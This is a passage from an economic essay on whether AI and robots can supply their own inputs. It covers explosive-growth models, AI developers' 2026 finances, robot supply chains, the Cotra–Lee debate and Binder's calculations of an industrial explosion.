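Their result depends on an elasticity of one between the tasks that people do and the tasks that AI does. In the example above, the newly automated tasks account for about 8% of costs. With an elasticity of one, every doubling of AI's output on those tasks raises total output by about 5.6%, no matter how many doublings came before. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the first doubling adds about 2.8%, and all later doublings together add less than one percentage point. The loop weakens because AI is producing more of what the economy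 already has enough of.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this. They consider bottlenecks important and say that their simple threshold rules them out, but they find that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. The Stanford model also includes research feedback, and growth explodes in some of its cases. The two sides therefore agree that research can feed back into growth, but they differ on substitution, on how fast machines take over new tasks, and on which research AI would speed up.

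Explosive growth can also take a long time to develop. In an early version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti used a simple equation in which growth speeds up as output rises. If growth starts at 1.4% and the feedback is 40% stronger than an explosion requires, income would take 178 years to become infinite. Crossing the 13% threshold would therefore not by itself make AI transformative soon enough for a government to plan for it.

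Past automation is hard to reconcile with the 13% figure. By ChatGPT's estimates, machines have taken over about 72% of the tasks that people did in 1950, yet growth hasn't exploded. With an elasticity of one and equally important tasks, that much automation would have raised capital's share of income from 33% to 81%, but the share rose only from 35% to 42%. Davidson and colleagues could fairly reply that their model concerns AI that does research, which earlier machines did very little of. That would explain why growth hasn't exploded, but not why capital's share rose so little.

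### Do machines need the tasks that people keep?

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, including comforting a confused patient with dementia through the night, teaching a kindergarten class, playing professional sport, negotiating a delicate deal and rewiring a renovated building. A growing robot industry would need electricians and perhaps negotiators, but not professional athletes.

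Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, similarly distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for continued growth, from supplementary work, which is not. He argues that as computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some of the supplementary work to people. However, he assumes that enough computing power can do any valuable job, which is the point in dispute.

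Bayesian Investor applies the distinction to robots in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones. The blogger predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around 2030, and that AI will by then outperform people at whichever tasks growth requires. Energy might still limit growth, but labour mostly wouldn't, so the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

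The logic is sound, since the need for human work on a task can limit production only while machines can't do that task. The prediction about robots is much less convincing. The post argues that robot software already learns about as well as people do and mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. But such engineering can take a long time. Jones notes in his slides that more than twenty years have passed since DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless cars.

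The human tasks that matter most for the net-production criterion are those inside the machines' own supply chain. If people had to do 5% of all work but only 0.5% of the work of making robots, the stock of robots could grow much further than the economy as a whole. GDP might rise modestly, because people would still want nurses and teachers, while the number of machines grew hundreds of times larger. Anyone who tracked only GDP would miss a large change in physical and perhaps military power.

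### If physical work takes decades longer

AI has advanced much faster at mathematics than at handling objects. This fits Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) drops Restrepo's assumption that computers can replace all kinds of work at a similar cost.

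His numerical example has two kinds of work, cognitive and physical, each with a weight of one half. Replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and computing power grows by about 22% a year. Machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. For the roughly eighty years in between, workers receive half of all income. If machines could never do some essential physical task, workers would keep that half permanently.

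The dates themselves mean little, because Bara's starting supply of 10²² operations a year equals his own estimate of the world's capacity per second, and his workforce is only half a million people. The gap between the dates is more informative, because it depends only on the difference in computing required and on how fast computing power grows. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Davidson and colleagues. If that continued, the eighty-year gap would shrink to less than 14 years. The example ignores the motors, batteries and hands that robots also need, so the true delay might be longer than an estimate based on computing alone.

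Output can grow quickly even if physical work isn't automated for eighty years. Bara assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, so output grows at half the rate of computing power and rises more than 3,000-fold before machines can do any physical work. If physical and other work had to be combined in fixed proportions, output could at most double over the same period, and only once everyone had moved into physical jobs. The elasticity may therefore matter more than the date when robots catch up.

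### What would settle the question

Spending on tasks that AI can already do well would be one of the better tests of the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose that AI cuts the cost of checking contracts to a tenth. With an elasticity of one, firms would keep spending the same share of their budgets on it. With an elasticity of 0.3, that share would fall to about a fifth of its former level (0.1^0.7 ≈ 0.2), because firms would have little use for many more checked contracts. The comparison has to follow a fixed list of tasks, because an AI company's total revenue can rise as its models take over new tasks, even if spending on each old task collapses.

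The number of tasks left to people matters just as much. People's share would take almost 80 years to fall from 19% to 5% at the pace of automation that Jones and Tonetti estimate for private business since 1950, about 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year. It would take about 32 years at the computer industry's pace of 4.2%. Machines would have to take over about 28% of the remaining tasks every year for the share to fall that far in four years, roughly what Bayesian Investor's forecast would require. If automation were speeding up that much, surveys of what workers do should show it long before the growth figures could.

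The most useful evidence from the robot industry would be the hours of human work needed for each new robot, from mine to assembly line. If those hours kept falling as production grew, the ceiling on production would keep rising. If they levelled off while firms bid up the pay of the few people who could do the last tasks, the industry would be approaching the limit that applies when human work and other inputs must be used in fixed proportions. How soon it reached that limit would depend on how quickly other workers could learn those jobs.

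## How close today's AI and robots are to covering their own inputs

Companies publish what they earn and spend, but not the hours of human work behind each robot, so the money account is easier to fill in. The largest AI developers disclosed much of it in late 2026. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October and added its third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI presented its figures to investors on 10 November.

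### What a dollar of AI revenue costs

Whether AI covers its costs depends on which costs one counts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion running its models for customers. That left 85 cents of every dollar, compared with 12 cents a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Marketing and fees paid to companies that resell Claude reduced the remainder to 66 cents. Computing for training, research and internal use took at least another 36 cents. After salaries and other expenses, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million, or about 4 cents per dollar of revenue.

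Counting only the cost of serving customers is too lenient. Few customers would keep paying for an old model while rivals improved theirs, so a developer has to train new models, just as a bicycle factory has to replace its welding machines. But counting all the research is too strict, because some of it does more than keep the company level with its rivals. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its computing between uses, so outsiders can't tell how much goes to replacing old models and how much to growth.

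Growth alone can explain why a developer loses a lot of money while making a healthy margin on every customer. The LessWrong discussion *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* shows this with arithmetic. Suppose a developer charges customers twice what it costs to serve them. If it uses half its chips for customers, the revenue pays for all its chips, and it can use the other half for research. Now suppose it will need three times as many chips next year, half of them for customers, and wants to use as many for research this year as it will use for customers next year. Its research alone would need one and a half times the chips it has now, which is more than its revenue can pay for.

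The third-quarter results show how differently the two leading developers stand.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | About +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Operating result including stock pay | −$0.6 billion | About −$13.5 billion |
| Operating cost per dollar of revenue | $1.03 | About $2.35 |

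Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. In the filing, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company blamed its return to a loss in the third quarter mainly on two items. One was $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. The other was a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, without which the company would have made about $1.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates in *The finances of AI* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, so it bought about half at the higher price.

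OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. Its adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Its loss per dollar of revenue shrank from about $1.50 to $1.09. Those ratios imply second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue since then came with about $1.25 of extra cost, so more sales on the same terms would not have brought OpenAI to break-even.

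The two companies' revenues aren't quite comparable. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of these sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). This accounting difference affects the revenue and the ratios, but it can't explain the gap of nearly $13 billion between the two operating losses.

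A much larger figure in the news, Anthropic's reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, deserves little weight. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of it came from loans that investors can exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the right to those shares, and accountants had to record the increase as a loss even though it used up no chips or cash.

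Older estimates suggest that the business has changed a lot. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* put OpenAI's revenue from GPT-5 and the models sold with it at about $6 billion, and the cost of running them at $4 billion. That left a gross margin of around 30%, nearly all of which went to offices, administration and other costs. Anthropic's 85% is for a different company and divides costs differently, but accounting alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

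### Growth that investors and lenders pay for

Anthropic has so far used little of its investors' money. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand when it filed, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In November it sold another 956 million shares at $83 each, for about $79 billion before fees.

Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Most of that spending is still to come. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five biggest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. At the end of October, Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

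Computing took a little over half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. For those five deals to take half of its revenue, the company will need about $206 billion a year, two and a half times its October pace. It would get there in about seven months if revenue kept growing at its third-quarter rate of 47% a quarter, but would need almost two and a half years at 10% a quarter. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) likewise concludes that Anthropic can easily pay if its growth continues, but could struggle if demand for its coding tools is close to saturation. Anthropic can leave the deal with SpaceXAI at 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it has few ways to leave the other four.

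Some of the money also circulates among AI companies. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. If a supplier invests $1 billion in a developer that spends it on the supplier's chips, the supplier's sales rise even though no outside customer has bought anything. Sales to outside customers are therefore better evidence of a surplus than sales between AI companies.

The companies that build the data centres have started to spend more than they take in. According to a Reuters analysis reproduced in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated $542.9 billion from their operations in the first nine months of 2026 and made capital investments of $556.9 billion, whereas a year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over. Much of the cash comes from advertising, online shopping and ordinary software, so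 older businesses are helping to pay for the growth of AI, and lenders increasingly cover the shortfall. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that the first four of these companies invested over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year before.

A company can run a cash deficit of this kind even if its data centres pay for themselves. Suppose each data centre costs $10 billion and returns $3 billion a year for the next five years, or $15 billion in total. A company that doubles its spending on new data centres every year will still take in only about 29 cents for every dollar it spends, because most of its data centres are too new to have returned much. A company whose data centres never paid off would also report a deficit, so cash flow can't show whether data centres pay for themselves.

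Depreciation, the annual allowance for wear and obsolescence, is more useful here because it spreads the cost of each chip over its life. *New data suggests AI investments are starting to pay off* reports an analysis of more than 1,000 AI companies by the research firm Exponential View. It found that revenue had risen above depreciation, but that depreciation still equalled more than two-thirds of revenue. Electricity, staff, interest and other running costs have to come out of what remains. On these figures, the industry as a whole can replace its chips as they wear out, but it may not have much left after paying its other costs.

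In 2023, Gerald put the AI industry in his investment stage. Anthropic has since come close to his economic stage, in which revenue covers all costs, including research. OpenAI has not, and data centre builders still need outside money.

### A shop and a taxi fleet

AI developers sell a service to people who decide how to use it, so a tougher test of whether AI can cover its costs is to let it run a business. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs gave a Claude model about $1,000 to manage a small shop in Anthropic's office for roughly a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people filled the shelves. It lost about a fifth of its money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to almost anyone who asked.

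Newer models with better tools did better later that year, though results were mixed enough that Cotra still cited the vending machine when she denied that Claude Opus 4.5 was AGI. These experiments are old by AI standards, and a current model might well make a steady profit. But that would show only that an AI can replace a shop manager, since people would still make, deliver and shelve the snacks.

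Waymo is a better test, because its cars do physical work among the public. In 2023, Gerald judged that driverless taxis didn't cover their costs. Waymo had a clearly public service in one city then and has since grown to eleven, though some may still have a waiting list. Christiano found that people in San Francisco used it because they liked it and no longer for the novelty.

This expansion doesn't show whether the taxis make money. Even if each taxi does, the company that owns them can lose money. Suppose that each car brings in $180,000 a year in fares. Charging, cleaning, insurance and remote staff cost $100,000, and another $30,000 is set aside to replace the car. That leaves $50,000 per car. If the company spends $1 billion a year on engineering, it loses $850 million with 3,000 cars and breaks even with 20,000. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Gerald's standard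 counts research and development, so a taxi that fails it in a small fleet can pass in a larger one.

Waymo's record fits Lee's view better than Gerald's expectation that a profitable fleet would expand everywhere at once. In the conversation with Cotra, Lee said that Waymo's technology basically works now, but that building factories and getting regulatory approval will still take years. He had seen something similar with Starship, whose small robots deliver lunches along pavements. Six years before the conversation, he wrote that the robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough. He suspects the obstacles were low margins, the engineering needed to make the robots reliable, and the people needed to maintain them.

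Even a very profitable fleet of self-driving taxis or delivery robots would produce almost none of its own inputs, since the machines don't mine lithium or build their replacements.

### Following a dollar along the supply chain

Anthropic employs few people for its size. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), it had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million of revenue per employee over the previous year, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. But most of the people who keep Claude running work for other companies, which make chips, build data centres and operate power stations, so a useful measure has to include them.

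Trammell, in *What (and how far off) is self-replicating capital?*, proposes a measure called the *network-adjusted private capital share*. When someone buys a robot, its maker pays part of the price to its owners, part to its workers and part in taxes. The rest goes to suppliers, who divide their revenue in the same way, as do their own suppliers, and so on until owners, workers and governments have received the whole price. The measure is the amount that went to owners divided by the total that went to owners and workers. Trammell leaves out taxes because a change in the tax code doesn't automate anything.

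Suppose a robot costs $100. Its maker spends $50 on parts and $30 on wages, and keeps $20 as a return on its capital. The makers of the parts pay half their revenue to capital and half to labour. Capital receives $20 directly and $25 through the parts, so its share of the price is 45%. If the maker automates assembly and the price stays the same, the $30 that went to assembly workers goes to capital instead, and the share rises to 75%. It can't rise further until somebody automates parts production.

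Real supply chains loop back on themselves, since chip makers buy computers and computer makers buy chips. Trammell handles this with official American statistics on 71 industries. Let *D* be a table that shows how much each industry spends on the products of every other per dollar of revenue, and let *v* stand for one dollar spent on the product in question. The suppliers receive *Dv*, their suppliers receive *D*²*v*, and the total revenue along the chain is

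*v* + *Dv* + *D*²*v* + … = (*I* − *D*)⁻¹*v*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. Multiplying each industry's total by the fraction that it pays to capital, and adding up, gives capital's part of the original dollar. The same sum for wages gives labour's part.

The statistics have no category for robots, so Trammell looked at computers and electronic products. Their capital share was about 40%, roughly the same as for the American economy overall, and showed no trend over several decades up to 2023. Imports could have been hiding a trend, so he also checked international data that follow supply chains across borders, and found no trend there either. He warns that he made the calculation a year before publishing it and may have missed some details in the data.

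Trammell acknowledges that a product can score high on this measure for reasons unrelated to automation. The product with the highest share is usually crude oil. An oil field counts as capital, so most of the price of a barrel goes to the field's owner, even though people still have to drill the wells and run the pumps.

Market power can have the same effect. Suppose a chip sells for $100, of which workers along the supply chain receive $60 and owners $40. If a shortage lets the seller double the price without changing production, owners receive $140 out of $200, and the capital share rises from 40% to 70%. The AI boom may therefore have increased the figure for computers since 2023 just by raising profits.

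A more technical problem is that *D* leaves out the replacement of worn-out machinery, because national accounts treat the purchase of a new welding machine as investment, not as an input that the factory uses up. In the automated version of the robot example, the assembler's owners receive $50 per robot. If they need $20 of that to replace worn machines, and half the price of those machines goes to workers, another $10 should count as labour's, which lowers the share from 75% to 65%. Trammell writes that a product with a share of 100% could go on multiplying if everyone died, but that follows only if the machines that make it, and the machines that make those, also have a share of 100%.

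Even the lack of a trend is hard to interpret. Capital's share of American income has risen only slightly since 1950, although by Jones and Tonetti's estimates machines have taken over most of the tasks that people did then. A share of 40% could therefore occur alongside a lot of automation. It does show that owners of capital received far less than the whole price, and that people still did a lot of paid work somewhere in the chain. Measuring how much work they did would require counting hours.

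### Robots that exist, and the work people still do for them

Humanoid robots are still rare. Cotra thought manufacturers were making thousands or tens of thousands a year, and agreed with Lee that those robots weren't very useful yet. Conventional industrial robots, usually arms bolted to the floor, are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 installed in factories in 2024.

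Some of those arms help make others. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has long used its own robots to build robots, and parts of its plant can run unattended for weeks. This is evidence that machines can do final assembly, the easiest stage to automate because engineers can arrange every part in advance. But the motors, chips, steel and electricity still come from outside, so it is weak evidence that robots can supply their own inputs.

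Poor reliability and limited usefulness probably do more than price to keep humanoid robots out of workplaces. The Chinese company Unitree began selling a small humanoid, the G1, for about $16,000 in 2024, roughly half the price of the robot in the earlier break-even example. Lee contrasted the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

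Repairs can eliminate what looks like a large surplus. Suppose a robot works around the clock at 10% of human productivity. In a week it does as much as a person would in 16.8 hours. If it then breaks down and a technician needs two eight-hour days to replace a worn elbow motor, the repair takes almost as much work as the robot has done. If the motor lasts ten weeks, the repair takes less than a tenth as much work as the robot has done. Gerald's clumsy machines would therefore have to last, or other machines would have to repair them.

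Most of the human work lies further back in the supply chain. Lee mentioned mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and crawling under buildings to connect them. He thought automation had already taken over most routine tasks in chip plants, and that people were there largely to fix machines when they break, including at night.

These jobs are also scattered. If a copper mine in Chile needs someone for 1% of the work, that person has to be at the mine. Suppose 50,000 sites each need one person within reach at all times, which takes about five people per site to cover nights, weekends and holidays. That is 250,000 people, even if each does only ten minutes of useful work a day. As machines take over routine tasks, the hours of human work may fall quickly while the number of people who must be available hardly changes.

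### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI, which could keep multiplying if everyone died, is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Lee thinks a society in which people with earpieces follow an AI's instructions would be possible in principle a decade or more before self-sufficient AI, but would need tens of millions of people. Cotra considers it plausible that thousands would be enough, alongside millions of robots.

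Cotra and Lee disagree largely about why today's humanoids do so little. Cotra suspects that software limits them, because she thinks it also held back self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing bodies useful, and factories are already making more of them every year. Lee suspects that the bodies limit them too. He pointed out that robots can walk and even dance fairly easily, but picking up an object without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which people judge using the many touch sensors in their hands.

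Collier brought up an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so developers can't collect the data to train a robot. She had also seen a reply that cameras don't match the human eye either, but driverless cars compensate with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot hand might likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared.

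Remote control can help show whether a robot fails at a job because of its hands or its software. If a skilled electrician can wire a fuse box by operating the robot from another room, its hands are good enough and the software is at fault. If she can't, better software alone probably won't be enough. Companies could run this test now, one job at a time.

Lee's doubts about robots matching the human body go beyond hands. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. Ordinary factories also can't make parts that heal as a cut finger does. He thinks robots may need a different kind of technology to match the body, and that even very capable AI might take decades to develop it. But he conceded that a large supply of cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned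 the world's machines, perhaps with bigger knobs. His objection to robots' hands therefore counts much less against net production than against human parity.

Lee and Cotra are closer on how fast production could grow. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. If factories made 10,000 suitable robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, the total, ignoring wear, would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth, which roughly matches Lee's range. The total after ten years would be around 10 million, which might be enough for Cotra, who spoke of millions of bodies, but not for Lee. The main question is whether the robots on sale today count as the start of this growth. Lee says they don't, because nobody has yet built a body with the required abilities, cost and durability.

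Chip-making also depends on *tacit knowledge*, what experienced workers know but have never written down. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, since automating those jobs would be profitable. She also said a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

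At the 10% yearly failure rate in the earlier example, more than half the chips would still work after five years, but only 12% would after twenty. So an AI that could relearn chip-making in five years would probably survive Lee's scenario, but one that took decades might not. Tacit knowledge is a smaller obstacle to net production, because the Taiwanese experts would still be at work and could pass on what they know.

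Lee also questioned whether automating a chip plant would pay. Automation would save thousands of salaries, but he doubted that it would make the plant run much faster. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can produce, and they will press it hard to expand. Anthropic's accounts support her point about demand, since the company paid a steep premium for $5 billion of computing at short notice and has promised to spend hundreds of billions more. The accounts don't show that a lack of workers limits the supply of chips. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but suspected that the scarce input was expertise that is hard to move from Taiwan to America. If so, robots that could do only routine jobs wouldn't relieve the shortage.

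Asked what they would watch over the next two or three years, they named several of the same things.

| Observation | Effect on Cotra's forecast | Effect on Lee's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robot software stops improving | Later, for the route through robots | Not stated |
| Rapid growth in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones | Supports it | Earlier |
| Humanoids become much cheaper and easier to repair | Not stated | Earlier |
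| Specialised robots take over more of the supply chain, but few companies make humanoids | Supports it | Confirms that people remain essential |
| Little new automation of any kind in chips, power and mining | Later | Not stated |

Cotra would also like to know whether somebody could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows. A hand that nobody could build at any price would be a scientific problem, which is much harder to forecast. None of these signs would be conclusive for her, because tiny self-copying machines might make the robots unnecessary.

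The fourth row of the table is the most useful because Lee and Cotra would draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Lee expects specialised machines to be cheaper than humanoids for most jobs, with a person nearby to carry parts, unload the truck and make repairs. He would take a boom in such machines as evidence that companies can't replace that person, while Cotra would take it as evidence that machines are taking over the supply chain one task at a time. Lee has a point about self-sufficiency, since one irreplaceable person per site is enough to prevent it. The shape of the robot doesn't matter for net production, and the boom would count as progress as long as each new machine needed fewer hours of human work than the last.

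## What happens to the economy when machines can build more machines

When a bicycle maker opens a second factory today, it has to find a second set of workers, and where nearly everyone already has a job, they have to come from other firms. A country that built factories much faster than its workforce grew would end up with empty ones. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, says this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment.

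Self-supply removes this limit. Suppose the second factory costs $10 million, and 100 robots at $30,000 each could do the work of its staff. The robots would add $3 million to the cost, but the owner could order them as she orders welding machines, from a factory where robots also do the work. The tenth factory would be no harder to staff than the second. The reproduction number of capital would then no longer fall as machines accumulated, and growth could compound until something other than labour ran short.

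### Von Neumann's calculation with two goods

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the *maximum growth rate*, which is how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Two goods, machines and materials, are enough to show the method.

| To make one | Machines used | Units of materials used |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unit of materials | 0.5 | 0.2 |

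The table includes no people, so this economy makes all its own inputs. Suppose it produces 100 machines and 77.5 units of materials. Making the machines uses 20 machines and 30 units of materials, and making the materials uses about 38.7 machines and 15.5 units of materials. Together they use 58.7 machines and 45.5 units of materials, which is 58.7% of the output of each. If all the output is used as inputs in the next period, the economy can produce 1/0.587 ≈ 1.70 times as much, so it can grow by 70% per period.

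The number 0.587 is the largest *eigenvalue* of the table. Most mixes of the two goods require inputs in different proportions from the mix itself. An eigenvalue belongs to a mix that requires inputs in its own proportions, and gives their size relative to the output. For this table it solves

(0.2 − λ)² = 0.5 × 0.3

so λ = 0.2 + √0.15 ≈ 0.587, and the maximum growth rate is 1/λ − 1. No other mix can keep up faster growth.

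If making each good took twice as much of every input, λ would be 1.17 and the economy would shrink by about 15% per period, even with everything reinvested. Gerald's clumsy machines could use up to about 1.7 times the original inputs and still maintain their numbers.

An economy that starts with the wrong mix of machines and materials has to correct it first. With 100 machines but only 40 units of materials, it could make at most 88 machines and 68 units of materials in the best proportions. It would have fewer machines after one period than at the start, and would then begin to grow by 70% per period.

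The example assumes that machines, like materials, are used up in one period. If four-fifths of the machines survived each period, the maximum would rise from 70% to about 113%. A realistic calculation therefore has to treat the equipment an industry owns separately from the materials it uses up.

### Growth in an American economy run by robots

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first of Binder's technical posts on the subject, extends the method to nearly 400 American industries. Binder began with government tables for 2017 that record what each industry buys from every other. He added each industry's equipment and buildings, how fast they wear out, and the roads, water systems and public power plants that private firms rely on. Then he removed all the workers and added two new industries, one that builds robot bodies and one that sells computing.

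The study assumes full automation and no other technical progress. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it works around the clock. A server with its share of a data centre costs $425,000 and does the mental work of about 130 workers. Binder lowered his growth rates somewhat in May 2026 after recalculating these costs. The revised maximum growth rate is 0.56 a year if plants keep their present hours and 0.79 if they run day and night with realistic pauses for maintenance. These rates are continuously compounded, so output would be 75% to 120% larger after a year.

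He then subtracted for several things that would slow growth.

| Maximum growth rate per year (doubling time) | Today's hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| If labour were free | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.85 (10 months) |
| With robots and computing to pay for | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (11 months) |
| With doubled mining and fuel costs as well | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) |
| With construction delays as well | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) |
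| With people consuming part of the output as well | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.32 (26 months) |

Even the lowest figure, 0.23, means growth of about 26% a year. That is within the 20–30% that Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires, although Binder measures physical output rather than GDP.

His article for general readers plays down uncertainty about the cost of robots and computing. It says that a tenfold rise would not affect growth significantly, but in the revised post such a rise lowers the maximum by about two-fifths, from 0.56 to 0.33 at today's hours and from 0.79 to 0.46 around the clock. The increase may also be more than tenfold, since plausible estimates of the computation needed to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000.

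The tenfold case also roughly shows what clumsy machines could do, because a robot that works at a tenth of human speed costs as much per unit of work as a full-speed robot at ten times the price. An economy run by such robots could still double in 18 to 25 months if the robots and their computers wasted time but not materials, and if they could do every job in the supply chain, however slowly.

Binder defines AGI by human parity, but his calculation doesn't require full parity. The growing economy consists mostly of construction, machinery and metals, so the calculation doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, while robot factories and data centres together make up only about 2%.

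The calculation gives no date for any of this and no probability that machines will be able to do all these jobs. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks such analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right. Binder concludes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

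### Getting there from today's economy

America has plenty of houses, shops and hospitals but makes few machine tools, so it resembles the economy with too little material. To estimate how long correcting this mix would take, Binder used a coarser table of 71 industries. He imagined a planner who directs investment to make the economy grow as fast as possible while keeping everyone's consumption at its present level.

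Output of machinery and metals would double within months, because it starts far below what a growing economy needs. Among the essential industries, electricity and other utilities would take longest, because they are already large and new power stations need a lot of equipment. Their output would take 4.3 years to double at today's hours, or 2.4 years if plants ran around the clock. The second doubling would take another 1.9 or 1.4 years, respectively, as the economy approached its fastest-growing mix of industries. Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, because people still need most of them and houses contain little that is useful for making steel.

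These times assume that new capital comes into use as soon as it is built, and that people consume no more than they do today. If half of output went to consumption and new equipment took half a year to come into use, the first doubling of electricity would take 4.3 years even with plants running around the clock, and the second would take another 2.3. With 70% going to consumption and a delay of one year, the first doubling would take 6.7 years.

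Assuming a planner is generous, because real investors would duplicate one another's projects, misjudge which machines would be scarce and wait to see whether the robots worked. But some of the shift towards robots and power stations would probably happen before full automation, which would shorten the rest of it. A first doubling within four to seven years of full automation seems a fair reading of Binder's results, and doubling every year would come only later.

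### Chips, minerals, oil and time

Several readers of Binder's posts expected chips to slow growth. Advanced chip plants are extremely complex, and their lithography machines take a long time to make. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, so the economy could start making them early and build more chip plants than usual. He admitted that the broad categories in his tables might hide a bottleneck.

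An input can be hard to expand even if it accounts for a small share of spending. Suppose chip output took three years to double while everything else doubled every year. After three years the economy would make eight times as much of everything else but only twice as many chips, so each new robot would have a quarter of the computing. Better software might make up for this. The computing that many AI capabilities require has roughly halved each year, according to research cited in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023). At that pace, a robot would need only an eighth as much after three years. But this relies on technical progress, which Binder's calculation excludes, so chips remain the least settled of the physical objections.

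Minerals are a weaker objection. Miners would have to dig poorer ores, which takes more equipment per tonne. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings, and iron about one and a half times. Together these increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Copper is the most worrying, because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the number of buildings and machines would require mining about that much again. In an economy ten times the present size, miners might be working ores with only 0.15% copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take hundreds of times more energy. Manufacturers could use aluminium instead for most wiring, but cables and motors would be bulkier.

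Oil would run short much sooner, because people have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and building an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of the rest. If oil and gas took five times as much equipment to extract, maximum growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that switched entirely to electricity could grow at about 0.50 with nuclear power or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at the costs forecast for 2030. Binder agrees with a critic that four hours isn't enough for reliable power, so the solar figure is probably too high.

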